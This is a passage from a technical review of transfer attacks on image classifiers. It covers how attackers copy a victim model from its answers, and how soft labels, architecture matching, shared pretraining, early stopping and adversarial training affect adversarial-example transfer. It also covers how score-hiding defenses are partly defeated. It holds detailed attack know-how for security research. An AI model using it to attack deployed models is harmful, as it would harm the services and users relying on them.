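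The labels-only figures are odd, though, because targeted and untargeted attacks have practically the same rate in two of the three rows. Targeted attacks are normally much harder, as they are in the one-step row. The paper does not explain the near-identical rates, which make the exact size of the gain doubtful. The five older attacks in the same comparison gained much less, with untargeted rates rising by 0.2 to 1.4 points under the iterated method. Four of them transferred less than 20% of the time with labels, so their surrogates may have been too poor to benefit, but the fifth started at 55.43% and rose only to 56.83%.

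Zhou and colleagues, whose attacker trains a generator to make the queries, also found in their digit experiments that adversarial examples transferred more often when the copy was trained on probabilities. Targeted examples made by the iterated method transferred 57.22% of the time from the copy trained on probabilities and 29.18% from the copy trained on labels. Untargeted rates were higher with probabilities for all four attack methods, by 9 to 34 percentage points. The one-step attack gained the most, the reverse of what Shi and colleagues found.

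Zhou and colleagues' comparison varied more than the type of output the victim returned. They trained the labels-only surrogate with cross-entropy, and the surrogate that received probabilities with a direct measure of the distance between its outputs and the victim's. The generator also learned from the victim's outputs, so the two surrogates trained on different images. Probabilities helped in all three studies, but how much depended heavily on the method.

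### Returning only the top five probabilities

A service can also return probabilities for only the most likely classes. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on the 1,000-class ImageNet classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They trained surrogates on either all 1,000 probabilities or only the five largest.

Hiding the other 995 probabilities barely changed fidelity, which the researchers measured here by comparing each model's five most probable classes. Fidelity fell from 96.24% to 95.85% for the larger surrogate, trained on the full set of ImageNet photographs, and rose from 94.64% to 94.87% for the smaller one. Across all six comparisons, the change ranged from a loss of 0.62 percentage points to a gain of 0.34.

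Jagielski and colleagues did not measure transfer for these surrogates. Their fidelity measure also depends on the same five classes that the victim revealed, so it could miss a loss of information about the other classes. That loss might matter to an attacker whose target class is seldom among the victim's top five. They also did not train a surrogate on the victim's hard labels alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much protection a service would gain by hiding all its probabilities. In *Black-Box Dissector*, the accuracy of CIFAR-10 copies fell as the victim revealed probabilities for fewer classes.

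### Would soft labels from another model work as well?

Soft labels might improve transfer by making the surrogate smoother, rather than by teaching the attacker more about the victim. Training on hard labels keeps rewarding the surrogate for greater confidence, as the cat example shows, while a soft label sets a finite target. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, adversarial examples from smoother surrogates tended to transfer better. If smoothness is the whole explanation, soft labels from another model should help as much as the victim's own.

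In *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022) trained surrogates on soft labels without querying the victims. They first trained an ordinary network, the teacher, on true labels, then trained a surrogate of the same design on the teacher's probabilities. "Dark knowledge" refers to the information in a model's full set of probabilities, such as which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s.

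In the main ImageNet experiment, they also altered the surrogate's training images with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, and had the teacher label the combined picture. They generated untargeted examples with a strong iterated attack at an $\varepsilon$ of 16 out of 255 and tested them on nine public models, six of which had defenses. A ResNet18 surrogate trained this way had transfer rates 10.7 to 21.6 percentage points higher than an ordinary ResNet18. Against one undefended model, for example, the rate rose from 81.7% to 92.4%.

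Soft labels can therefore improve a surrogate's transfer a good deal even when they contain nothing specific to the victim. CutMix accounts for some of the improvement, but on ImageNet the soft labels helped without it. Transfer rose steadily as the researchers replaced more of the true label with the teacher's probabilities, and was highest when they used the probabilities alone.

Soft labels alone barely changed transfer on CIFAR-10. With the one-step attack, transfer changed by between −1.8 and +3.1 points across six pairings of surrogate and victim. The teacher was almost completely confident about most of its training images, so its soft labels were close to hard ones. With CutMix images, on which the teacher was less confident, transfer was 17.7 to 27.0 points higher than with the ordinary surrogates.

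Smoothness alone doesn't explain these results well. Standard CutMix also uses soft labels, but it sets them by area. If 30% of the combined picture comes from a dog photo and the rest from a cat photo, the label is 0.3 dog and 0.7 cat, whatever the picture looks like. On ImageNet, surrogates trained with these labels did worse than ordinary ones against all nine victims. Against the undefended model mentioned above, transfer fell from 81.7% to 74.0%. Mixup, which blends two whole photos and their labels, lowered it to 77.8%.

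Zhang and colleagues likewise found that CutMix, Mixup and label smoothing all made the surrogate's gradients less aligned with those of other models. Label smoothing moves a fixed share of the probability from the true class to the other classes, whatever the image resembles. Softening the labels is therefore not enough to improve transfer.

The information in the probabilities about which classes each image resembles seems to matter. Different networks trained for the same task probably learn many of the same resemblances, so any competent teacher could supply them. However, Yang and colleagues did not measure smoothness, which their teacher's labels may also have changed.

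Their experiment also leaves open how much the victim's own probabilities would add. A researcher could measure this by training the same surrogate on the same images three times, once each with the victim's probabilities, another model's probabilities and the victim's hard labels. Neither Juuti and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested another model's probabilities, so some of the gains they attribute to the victim's scores might have been available without querying the victim for those scores.

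### Hiding, rounding or perturbing the scores

A defender who returns only labels can expect to reduce transfer but not to prevent it. Adversarial examples made on hard-label surrogates still fooled the digit classifier 48% of the time in Juuti and colleagues' test and the CIFAR-10 victim 70.79% of the time in Shi and colleagues'. The attacker can also make up for missing scores with more queries. In the two-dimensional example, each well-placed hard-label query halves the remaining range for $w$, so seven more would narrow it to less than 0.01. An attacker copying a deep network has to learn far more than one weight, but the same principle applies.

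An attacker can also produce soft labels without the victim's scores. *Black-Box Dissector* averages the surrogate's own outputs over several copies of an image, each with random patches blanked out. It also erases the part of an image that most influenced the surrogate's output and gets the victim's label for what remains, which can reveal the second most likely class. With 30,000 hard-label queries, untargeted examples from its ResNet-34 surrogate transferred to a CIFAR-10 victim 76.63% of the time at an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255, compared with 63.56% for the best earlier method. If a public model exists for the same task, the attacker could use that as a teacher instead, as Yang and colleagues did.

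Rounding defeats the weight-recovery attack described earlier, but it may do little against a trained surrogate. In the two-dimensional example, a probability of 0.525 rounds to 0.52, and the attacker can still place $w$ between about 2.0 and 2.2. Rounding hides more when the victim is confident. At $(0.5, -5)$, the victim returns 0.00, and the attacker learns only that $w$ is greater than about 1.16. Rounding would therefore protect least against queries near the boundary, which many attackers already try to make.

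Defenses that perturb the victim's answers can make a simple attack much less effective. *Black-Box Dissector* tested two of them on CIFAR-10. One mixes in wrong answers when a query looks unlike the victim's training data, and the other alters the probabilities to mislead the surrogate's training as much as possible.

| Defense at its strongest setting | Victim's accuracy | Accuracy of an earlier method's copy | Accuracy of the new method's copy |
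|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.56% | 74.44% | 80.47% |
| Wrong answers for unusual queries | 85.14% | 54.98% | 74.40% |
| Misleading probabilities | 89.45% | 58.01% | 79.23% |

Both defenses made the victim less accurate, and the new method's copy lost much less accuracy than the older method's. Without the surrogate's self-made soft labels, accuracy under the first defense fell to 61.81%, so the new method relied heavily on those labels. The paper did not test transfer under either defense, but the attack on MetaMind's classifier showed that a less accurate copy can still be harmful.

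## Does it help to give the copy the victim's architecture?

An attacker usually has to choose the surrogate's architecture without knowing the victim's. The choice could matter because a network's layers influence how it responds to inputs that its training data don't cover, and transfer depends on those inputs.

Papers use the phrase "same architecture" in several senses. In an exact match, the surrogate and the victim have the same layers, layer sizes and connections. Their weights still differ because each network was trained separately. In a family match, the two follow one design at different sizes. ResNet-18 and ResNet-152, for example, both add each block's input to its output, but one has 18 layers and the other 152. Two models can also share pretrained weights, meaning that both began as the same published network and were then trained further. Models with the same layers don't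 necessarily share any pretrained weights.

### How much a match can be worth

One of the largest reported gains comes from Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*. Their victim was a ResNet-18 that classified ImageNet photographs. They made targeted examples from 1,000 photographs in ten classes, using Liu and colleagues' method, which attacks four surrogates at once.

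| The four surrogates | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| A mixture: SqueezeNet, Inception, AlexNet and DenseNet | 14.6% |
| VGG networks | 18.1% |
| DenseNets | 25.5% |
| ResNets with 34 to 152 layers | 43% |
| Networks built from the victim's recovered architecture | 75.9% |

The recovered architecture lacked one normalization layer and had one extra activation layer, and some layer sizes remained uncertain. It still did 33 points better than a family match.

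Some of those 33 points may be due to size, since every other ResNet in the comparison was deeper than the victim. In another test, on a single pair of classes, Hu and colleagues drew sets of four surrogates at random. The sets averaged 17% success, and the best reached 34%. Every set that exceeded 20% contained a ResNet, so an attacker who can't identify the victim's family could benefit from including several families. But these results come from one victim, and the families might rank differently against another.

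In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tested six victims on CIFAR-10. They trained a surrogate of each type from scratch on CIFAR-10 rather than on the victims' answers, so their results show the effect of architecture separately from that of extraction. They used projected gradient descent with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.031, about 8/255, and made 5,000 attempts. The table shows how often each victim misclassified the examples, with exact architecture matches in bold.

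| Victim | ResNet-18 surrogate | ResNet-34 surrogate | ResNet-101 surrogate | VGG-11 surrogate | VGG-16 surrogate | AlexNet surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | **97.70%** | 97.21% | 92.53% | 65.86% | 74.00% | 10.11% |
| ResNet-34 | 90.72% | **92.46%** | 86.98% | 57.82% | 61.54% | 9.59% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.27% | 82.30% | **92.95%** | 57.52% | 54.23% | 10.19% |
| VGG-11 | 47.98% | 51.42% | 53.98% | **60.24%** | 41.60% | 11.60% |
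| VGG-16 | 86.64% | 85.60% | 83.04% | 65.50% | **74.29%** | 10.42% |
| AlexNet | 30.56% | 32.34% | 30.55% | 39.95% | 29.57% | **62.70%** |

The copy with the victim's architecture did best against five of the six victims. Its margin ranged from half a point for ResNet-18 to 23 points for AlexNet, an older and simpler network. The exception was VGG-16, which all three ResNet copies fooled more often than the VGG-16 copy did.

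The exception seems unlikely to be due to chance, although the rates vary. The researchers also trained four surrogates using reconstructions of VGG-16's architecture, and their adversarial examples fooled VGG-16 between 55.19% and 77.36% of the time. Even the best of these four did worse than the weakest ResNet, which reached 83.04%.

Choosing a surrogate from the victim's family did not help the attacker when the victim was a VGG. VGG-11 and VGG-16 were each a worse surrogate for the other than any ResNet was. The 18-layer and 34-layer ResNets, by contrast, were almost interchangeable.

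Part of the reason is that some networks make good surrogates against nearly everything, and some victims are easy for nearly everyone to fool. The grid lets one allow for both. Take ResNet-18 and VGG-16, add the two rates for matched pairs, subtract the two rates for mismatched pairs and halve the result:

$$\frac{(97.70 + 74.29) - (86.64 + 74.00)}{2} \approx 5.7$$

If a surrogate's general strength and a victim's general weakness simply add, this calculation cancels both and leaves the average benefit of matching, which is 5.7 points even for this pair. The benefit is positive for all 15 pairs of networks in the grid, from 1.1 points for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 to 59.9 for ResNet-18 and AlexNet. So matching helped on average in every pair, but against VGG-16 the ResNets' general strength outweighed that benefit.

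AlexNet is the extreme case. Its adversarial examples fooled the other five victims only 10% to 12% of the time, and networks of those types misclassified 7% to 11% of ordinary test images anyway, so an attacker who used AlexNet as the surrogate for a ResNet would have achieved almost nothing.

Maia and colleagues ran the same comparison on MNIST with two convolutional networks and two fully connected ones, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The surrogate with the victim's exact architecture worked best against all four victims, but sharing only the broad type helped little. One convolutional victim misclassified 88.4% of the examples from its exact match, 22.6% of those from the other convolutional network, and 21.9% and 23.9% of those from the two fully connected networks. Both fully connected surrogates fooled the other convolutional victim more often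 than the mismatched convolutional surrogate did.

### Surrogates trained on the victim's answers

Training a surrogate on the victim's answers might compensate for a difference in architecture. Juuti and colleagues tested this on MNIST with five architectures, ranging from a single layer to three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. They tried every pairing of victim and surrogate architectures, using about 12,800 queries and the same $\varepsilon$ of 64/255 as in their other experiments, and repeated each attack ten times. The paper reports results for mismatched architectures as relative changes from the matched case, and the untargeted transfer rates below are calculated from those changes.

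| Victim | 1-layer surrogate | 2-layer | 3-layer | 4-layer | 5-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | **99%** | 99% | 65% | 53% | 61% |
| 2 layers | 19% | **65%** | 17% | 16% | 25% |
| 3 layers | 12% | 12% | **78%** | 40% | 37% |
| 4 layers | 10% | 15% | 27% | **36%** | 36% |
| 5 layers | 5% | 5% | 11% | 17% | **16%** |

Of the 20 mismatches, 19 lowered the transfer rate, 17 of them by at least a quarter of its value and the other two by less than 1%. The worst mismatches gave the attacker little advantage over a random change of the same size, which fooled the team's usual four-layer digit classifier 7.5% of the time.

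Learning from the victim's answers therefore did not make up for the wrong architecture. The four-layer and five-layer networks were good substitutes for each other, as one would expect from their similar architectures. Success in the table also depended heavily on the victim. A surrogate with the same architecture as the five-layer victim fooled it only 16% of the time, while even the worst surrogate fooled the one-layer victim 53% of the time.

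Results on photographs are less uniform. *Black-Box Dissector* compares five surrogate architectures against a ResNet-34 victim trained on CIFAR-10. Each surrogate could use up to 30,000 hard-label queries, and the attack used an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255. The paper repeats the comparison for its own extraction method and two older ones, KnockoffNets and ActiveThief, testing ActiveThief with two different rules for choosing queries.

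| Surrogate | KnockoffNets | ActiveThief, first rule | ActiveThief, second rule | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 (exact match) | 57.85% | 57.44% | 63.56% | 76.63% |
| ResNet-18 | 63.33% | 57.90% | 66.76% | 74.10% |
| ResNet-50 | 52.04% | 57.01% | 58.19% | 74.28% |
| VGG-16 | 42.88% | 16.49% | 55.43% | 67.03% |
| DenseNet | 60.77% | 60.72% | 62.05% | 66.96% |

Using the victim's exact architecture, ResNet-34, gave the highest transfer rate only with the new method. With each of the three older methods, the smaller ResNet-18 did better than ResNet-34, and with two of them so did DenseNet, which belongs to another family. The extraction method mattered more than whether the architecture matched exactly or nearly. Changing the method while keeping ResNet-34 moved the transfer rate by as much as 19 points, while changing the architecture under the new method moved it by less than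 10.

Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Army of Thieves*, found a far larger effect with what looks like nearly the same setup. Their victim was again a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10 that returned hard labels, with 30,000 ImageNet photographs as queries and an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255. They trained five surrogates of different architectures on the same answers. The attacker chose photographs the surrogates disagreed about as the next queries and, after the queries ran out, trained the surrogates further on photographs they all labeled confidently.

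| Surrogate | Best accuracy | Best agreement with the victim | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B2 | 87.61% | 87.12% | 54.81% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.55% | 81.30% | 71.64% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.53% | 80.62% | 52.41% |
| ResNet-34 (exact match) | 74.21% | 75.33% | 97.64% |
| AlexNet | 63.93% | 64.31% | 59.66% |

The EfficientNet copy's predictions matched the victim's most often, but it was one of the two worst surrogates for an attack. The ResNet copy, which shared the victim's architecture, had the second-lowest agreement, yet its adversarial examples reduced the victim's accuracy from 92.18% to 0.6%. Jindal and colleagues conclude that EfficientNet and MobileNet predict well without learning the victim's decision boundaries, and that neither is a valid copy.

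A rate of 97.64% is surprisingly high for a copy that disagrees with its victim on a quarter of ordinary test images. In *Black-Box Dissector*, the copy with the victim's exact architecture reached at most 76.63% against the same kind of victim. Something besides architecture probably contributed, possibly shared pretrained weights.

Transfer can also be much lower when the architectures match. In *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, Coqueret and Sentieys (2023) attacked a digit classifier running on a small microcontroller. The victim and surrogate both had DenseNet-type designs, and the surrogate learned from the victim's labels for 6,000 MNIST images. Only 56.61% of the examples made by the iterated method transferred, although the changes were large. Their average L2 size was 5.80, equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by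 about a fifth of its range.

The microcontroller stored the victim's inputs, weights and intermediate values as 8-bit integers. This rounding can change a network's answers near a decision boundary and erase small changes to the input, and Coqueret and Sentieys suspect that it forced the attacker to make larger changes. Two networks with the same arrangement of layers can therefore differ in how the hardware computes them. The experiment didn't test a surrogate with a different architecture, so the 56.61% result shows that matching the architecture doesn't guarantee transfer, but it doesn't show how much the match helped.

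### Why the best architecture for agreement can be another one

Researchers who study extraction for its own sake often conclude that the victim's architecture hardly matters. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers and note that most attacks worked with a surrogate whose architecture differed from the victim's. Most studies that compared architectures recommended a surrogate at least as complex as the victim, but a few found that more complex surrogates did worse.

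Their own CIFAR-10 experiments show why such advice is unreliable. With 45,000 queries, a SimpleNet victim agreed with a SimpleNet surrogate on 90.61% of test images and with a larger ResNet-34 surrogate on 91.95%. With 1,000 queries against a ResNet-34 victim trained from scratch, a smaller ResNet-18 surrogate reached 82.50% agreement, compared with 78.74% for a matching ResNet-34.

Oliynyk and colleagues argue that an attacker should fit the surrogate's capacity to the data available for training it. A large network needs many images or varied ones, because it has more to learn and can go wrong in more ways. The victim may be far larger than its task requires, and copying its size would then only make the surrogate harder to train. They suggest that the attacker test candidate architectures on the original task with true labels and keep the one that learns it best.

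This is sound advice for agreement, and it does not conflict with the transfer results. In the comparison by Jindal and colleagues, the accuracies alone explain why EfficientNet came out ahead on agreement. By the lower limit on fidelity given earlier, a surrogate with 87.61% accuracy must agree with a victim of 92.18% accuracy on at least 79.79% of the test images. That is already more than the matching ResNet achieved. By the upper limit, a surrogate with 74.21% accuracy can't agree with this victim on more than 82.03%. No amount of similarity in the ResNet's inner workings could have lifted it to EfficientNet's 87.12% without making it a better classifier. (These limits are approximate, because the best accuracy and the best agreement may come from different stages of training.)

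Juuti and colleagues found the same split between agreement and transfer within a single experiment. Giving the surrogate more layers than the victim almost always preserved or raised their agreement on test digits, but it reduced transfer in almost every case. For the three-layer victim, transfer fell by about half.

A richer network can learn which digits the victim classifies as 7s while responding to different pixels. In the two-dimensional example, agreement on the line depends on capacity and training data. The data don't constrain the weight on $x_2$, so that weight depends on the network's default behavior, which is more likely to be the same in networks with the same layers.

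Capacity may still affect transfer when the candidate architectures are from the same family. In *Black-Box Dissector*, a ResNet-18 copy beat one with the victim's exact architecture under all three older methods, and Oliynyk and colleagues found ResNet-18 as faithful as ResNet-34 with up to 20,000 queries. If 30,000 photographs, many of which show none of the victim's classes, are too few to train the larger network well, its poor fit could reduce transfer more than matching the victim's architecture would increase it. Neither study tested this explanation.

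An attacker who is unsure which architecture to use can try several without sending more queries, because the victim's saved answers can train any number of surrogates. Jindal and colleagues tried five. Choosing the surrogate that agreed most with the victim would have selected EfficientNet, which had a transfer rate of 54.81%, compared with 97.64% for the ResNet. To choose well, the attacker would have to test a few adversarial examples from each surrogate on the victim.

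### Shared pretraining as a rival explanation

Many surrogates and victims begin as public networks trained on ImageNet. If a surrogate and its victim begin with the same weights, they may share weaknesses that come from those weights rather than from the architecture or the victim's answers.

The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Training there never changes a model's weight on $x_2$, so the victim must have started with its weight of 2. If the victim was trained from a public network, an attacker who starts from the same network also starts with a weight of 2 and keeps it. The surrogate's gradient then matches the victim's along $x_2$, even though no query has explored that direction. If the victim had started from random weights instead, the same attacker's weight on $x_2$ would match the victim's only by chance.

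The effect of shared starting weights is hard to separate from that of architecture, because published weights fit only the architecture they were trained for. All five surrogates in *Army of Thieves* started from ImageNet weights, but only the ResNet-34 could have started from the same weights as a ResNet-34 victim. The other four can show the effect of pretraining on the same photographs, but not the effect of sharing weights. The paper doesn't report whether the CIFAR-10 victim was pretrained, so the 97.64% could come from matching architecture, shared starting weights or both.

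When Juuti and colleagues compared their attacks with others, they pointed out that successful extraction attacks on harder datasets used a victim and a copy that were both fine-tuned from ImageNet classifiers, and that these attacks benefited from correlations between the pretrained networks.

Shared weights can't fully explain the benefit of matching, though. Neither the MNIST experiment by Juuti and colleagues nor the CIFAR-10 surrogates of Maia and colleagues used pretraining, and copies with the victim's exact architecture still did better in most comparisons. Those experiments are better evidence for an effect of architecture than *Army of Thieves*, although its result is more striking.

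Oliynyk and colleagues came closest to varying pretraining separately, though they measured agreement, not transfer. They used Stable Diffusion images as queries to copy their two ResNet-34 victims, one pretrained and one trained from scratch, with a SimpleNet surrogate without pretraining.

| Queries | Agreement with the ResNet-34 trained from scratch | Agreement with the pretrained ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
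| 1,000 | 24.58% | 23.57% |
| 5,000 | 37.78% | 35.04% |
| 10,000 | 43.49% | 38.28% |
| 20,000 | 54.81% | 44.95% |
| 45,000 | 68.34% | 51.01% |

By 45,000 queries the gap had grown to 17 points. More accurate victims are usually easier to copy faithfully, but here the pretrained victim was both more accurate and harder to copy. With a pretrained ResNet-18 surrogate, the gap was only about 3 points on the same pictures. The two surrogates also differ in architecture, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

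The error figures given earlier support this. Pretrained ResNet-34 surrogates repeated about half of the pretrained victim's errors but only about a fifth of those made by the victim trained from scratch. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that a surrogate copies mistakes better when both models began training in the same way, and they advise attackers who know the victim's training strategy to follow it.

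Research on robots gives a more direct sign that ancestry affects transfer, though from a more distant setting. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) attacks OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. OpenVLA's developers built it from Prismatic-7B, a public vision-language model. The attacker uses a public model to design a patch, then prints it and places it in the robot's view, without training a copy on the robot's answers.

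OpenVLA completed 68.75% of its tasks without an attack and 48.98% with a random patch. Patches designed on its direct ancestor cut the completion rate to between 33.2% and 41.4%, depending on the attacker's objective. With patches from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has the same language network but a different image encoder, the rate was between 43.78% and 44.9%. Patches from PaliGemma-3B, which shares neither part, did about as well as random ones. The paper attributes the patches' weakening effect to architectural distance. But the ancestor resembles OpenVLA in both its layers and the weights it passed on, so the comparison doesn't show how much each similarity matters.

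A controlled test would need two victims with the same architecture, one trained from public weights and the other from random ones. The researcher would attack each victim with two surrogates that share its architecture, one trained from the same public weights and the other from new random ones, then repeat the attacks with surrogates of a second architecture. If matching the architecture helps only when both victim and surrogate start from the public weights, the benefit comes from their shared starting weights, but if it helps equally in every case, the benefit comes from the architecture itself.

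### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Most of the networks above are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image and build up from local patterns. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. If layer structure matters, adversarial examples should transfer especially poorly between these two types. Recent studies have tested this with surrogates trained on true labels, not on a victim's answers.

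Attacks between vision transformers can work very well. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested classifiers of medical images and found success rates between 91.1% and 93.4% for every pairing of different vision transformers. Results for convolutional networks were uneven, and ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool. Success depended on the direction of the attack, as in the CIFAR-10 grid, where adversarial examples from VGG-11 fooled VGG-16 much more often than the reverse. Attackers can also exploit the components that transformers share. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues report strong transfer between vision transformers for attacks that manipulate image patches or the attention between them.

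The attack method greatly affects how often adversarial examples transfer between vision transformers and convolutional networks. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) used the vision transformer ViT-B as the surrogate and six convolutional networks as victims. A standard iterated attack with momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step's direction, succeeded about 51% of the time. An attack that also modified how the surrogate processes the image succeeded 84.3% of the time with the same networks.

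The same holds in the reverse direction. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), examples made on a ResNet-50 fooled four transformer-based victims 86.5% of the time on average, 13.7 points more than the best earlier attack. The new attack searches for changes through an image generator instead of altering pixels directly. According to the paper, examples from earlier attacks fitted the surrogate too closely because those attacks relied on pixel gradients and features peculiar to convolutional networks.

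How the surrogate was trained can also matter when one model is a convolutional network and the other is a transformer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples made with adversarially trained surrogates reduced victims' accuracy more than those made with ordinary surrogates, whichever of the two architectures the surrogate had.

These results suggest that a mismatched architecture is less of a fixed barrier than the older grids imply. The mismatch can reduce an attack's success less when the attacker uses a strong modern method than when they use the basic iterated attack. However, none of the extraction experiments described above included a vision transformer. Jindal and colleagues wanted to add one to their five surrogates but lacked the computing power, so it remains unclear whether a convolutional copy trained on a transformer's answers would share more of the transformer's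 weaknesses than one trained on true labels.

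## Can a less faithful copy be the better attacker?

An attacker also chooses when to stop training the surrogate and whether to train it on adversarial examples. Either choice can improve transfer while making the surrogate a worse classifier. Most of the evidence comes from independently trained models, which learn from true labels and never query a victim. The results are transfer rates and accuracies, not fidelity, but accuracy limits how high fidelity can be.

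### Stopping the training early

Miller and Vosoughi trained networks of five designs on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs (passes through the data) and saved the surrogate's weights during training. Engineers normally keep the version with the lowest loss on held-out images. Miller and Vosoughi compared that fully trained version with earlier ones by using each to attack separately trained victims of the same five designs. The table shows the victims' accuracy under the iterated attack with a ResNet18 surrogate and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, about 13/255. Lower accuracy means better transfer.

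| Victim | Accuracy with the fully trained surrogate | Accuracy with the best undertrained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 22.40% | 2.20% |
| SENet18 | 24.43% | 2.79% |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.36% | 2.79% |
| GoogLeNet | 35.42% | 5.61% |
| DenseNet121 | 21.60% | 2.13% |

In a test between two ResNet18 networks, the best surrogates came from the 20th to 40th epochs of training. The researchers picked the best epoch from the victims' errors, which an attacker couldn't see without submitting examples to them. But the same epoch was best against all the victims for every attack method except one, so an attacker could find it by testing on other models.

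Stopping training early made a surrogate with the victim's architecture far more dangerous, as the first row of the table shows. This supports Miller and Vosoughi, who reject the common assumption in robustness testing that the most dangerous surrogate is a separately trained network with the victim's architecture and training procedure. On ImageNet, undertrained surrogates with the victim's architecture also outperformed fully trained ones for four of the five architectures.

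They add that an undertrained surrogate can beat a fully trained one that shares the victim's architecture, even when its own architecture differs, but their ImageNet results support this less well. It held for a SENet18 victim, which kept 5.63% accuracy against a fully trained SENet18 surrogate and 2.33% against an undertrained ResNet18. Against ResNet18 and GoogLeNet victims, the best undertrained surrogate with a different architecture roughly tied with the fully trained surrogate that matched the victim. It did clearly worse against MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, so architecture still mattered when training stopped early.

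Their explanation is that long training adds bumps to the surrogate's loss that can trap an attack. They tested this with momentum, which helps an iterated attack escape such traps and so should help most on surrogates with high curvature. It did, with an average correlation of 0.86 between curvature and the benefit from momentum. With a fully trained ResNet18 surrogate, momentum lowered the ResNet18 victim's accuracy from 22.40% to 15.63%. With an undertrained one, it made no difference, presumably because the loss had few traps.

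Stopping training early doesn't always help. MobileNetV2's curvature had no dip partway through training, and stopping early hardly helped it on ImageNet. Stopping early also didn't help when the surrogate and victim were both adversarially trained.

An attacker with a stolen copy could save its weights during training and try the earlier versions without sending more training queries. It is uncertain how much this would help, because Miller and Vosoughi's surrogates were never trained on a victim's answers. Shi and colleagues saw transfer peak early and then decline, but during the stage of their attack that used no queries.

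### Smoothness and alignment pull against each other

Adversarial training can also make the surrogate's loss smoother. Zhang and colleagues explain why by splitting the training loss for an image into its ordinary loss and the most that an attack can add:

$$J_S(x) + \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon_{\text{train}}} \big[J_S(x+\delta) - J_S(x)\big]$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the size of the changes used in training, which the attacker can set separately from the $\varepsilon$ of the final attack. If the ordinary loss has a local minimum at $x$, its gradient there is zero, so for small changes the second term is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_S \varepsilon_{\text{train}}^2$, where $\sigma_S$ is the loss's largest curvature there. Training to lower the total therefore also lowers the curvature. Doubling $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ quadruples the curvature penalty.

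When Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates with increasing values of $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$, most of the gain in smoothness came at small values. The surrogates' gradient alignment with ordinary victims fell gradually and continued to fall after smoothness had leveled off. Transfer rose at first and then declined. Slight adversarial training can therefore help because it makes the surrogate much smoother while reducing alignment only a little, whereas stronger training keeps reducing alignment and adds little smoothness. The best $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ depended on the dataset and on the size of the final attack.

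The researchers suspect that alignment falls because the surrogate no longer learns from the same kind of data as the victim. Blanking out part of each image without changing its label reduced alignment less than the label-changing methods did, which fits this idea. But these methods also change the surrogate in other ways, so the researchers didn't isolate the cause.

The effect on transfer depends on how far the final attack moves the image. The table compares untargeted attacks made with ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates. The first two rows use ResNet18 surrogates on CIFAR-10, and the last uses ResNet50 surrogates on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

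| Victim | $\varepsilon$ = 4/255, ordinary / adversarially trained | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | 70.7% / 65.3% | 93.0% / 92.2% | 98.6% / 98.6% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 42.3% / 50.3% | 71.4% / 82.7% | 90.6% / 95.8% |
| VGG16, ImageNette | 11.2% / 14.7% | 28.7% / 52.1% | 61.7% / 96.5% |

On ImageNette, the benefit grew from 3.5 points at the smallest $\varepsilon$ to almost 35 at the largest. Against DenseNet121, adversarial training hurt at 4/255 and made no difference at 16/255, where nearly every example already fooled it. This roughly fits the earlier correlations, in which smoothness mattered more as steps got longer.

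Smoothness doesn't guarantee transfer. Label smoothing made the surrogates smoother on both datasets, yet it lowered untargeted transfer to a CIFAR-10 ResNet50 from 54.3% to 33.4% at a perturbation limit of 4/255. Zhang and colleagues also found that transfer was worst with the data changes that made the surrogates most accurate on new images.

An attacker can look for a training method that improves smoothness without giving up so much alignment. One candidate is sharpness-aware minimization, which seeks weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It raised the same transfer rate from 54.3% to 76.1%. Combining it with a penalty on how strongly the surrogate's outputs respond to its inputs raised the rate to 83.1%. The penalty alone made the surrogate smoother than sharpness-aware minimization did, but the resulting adversarial examples usually transferred slightly less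 well on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, they transferred better.

### Recent results on robust surrogates

Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether robust models are better surrogates. *Defense That Attacks* reports that robust models produce more transferable adversarial examples. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found no consistent relation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its examples transfer. Both studies used independently trained models.

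The finding by Fenaux and colleagues is narrower than it may appear. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by how well they withstood a strong direct attack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each of these ten as a surrogate against the other defended models. For their nine attack methods, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and its transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5.

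All ten surrogates were defended, so the test compares more robust models with less robust ones and includes no undefended ones. With only ten surrogates, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relation.

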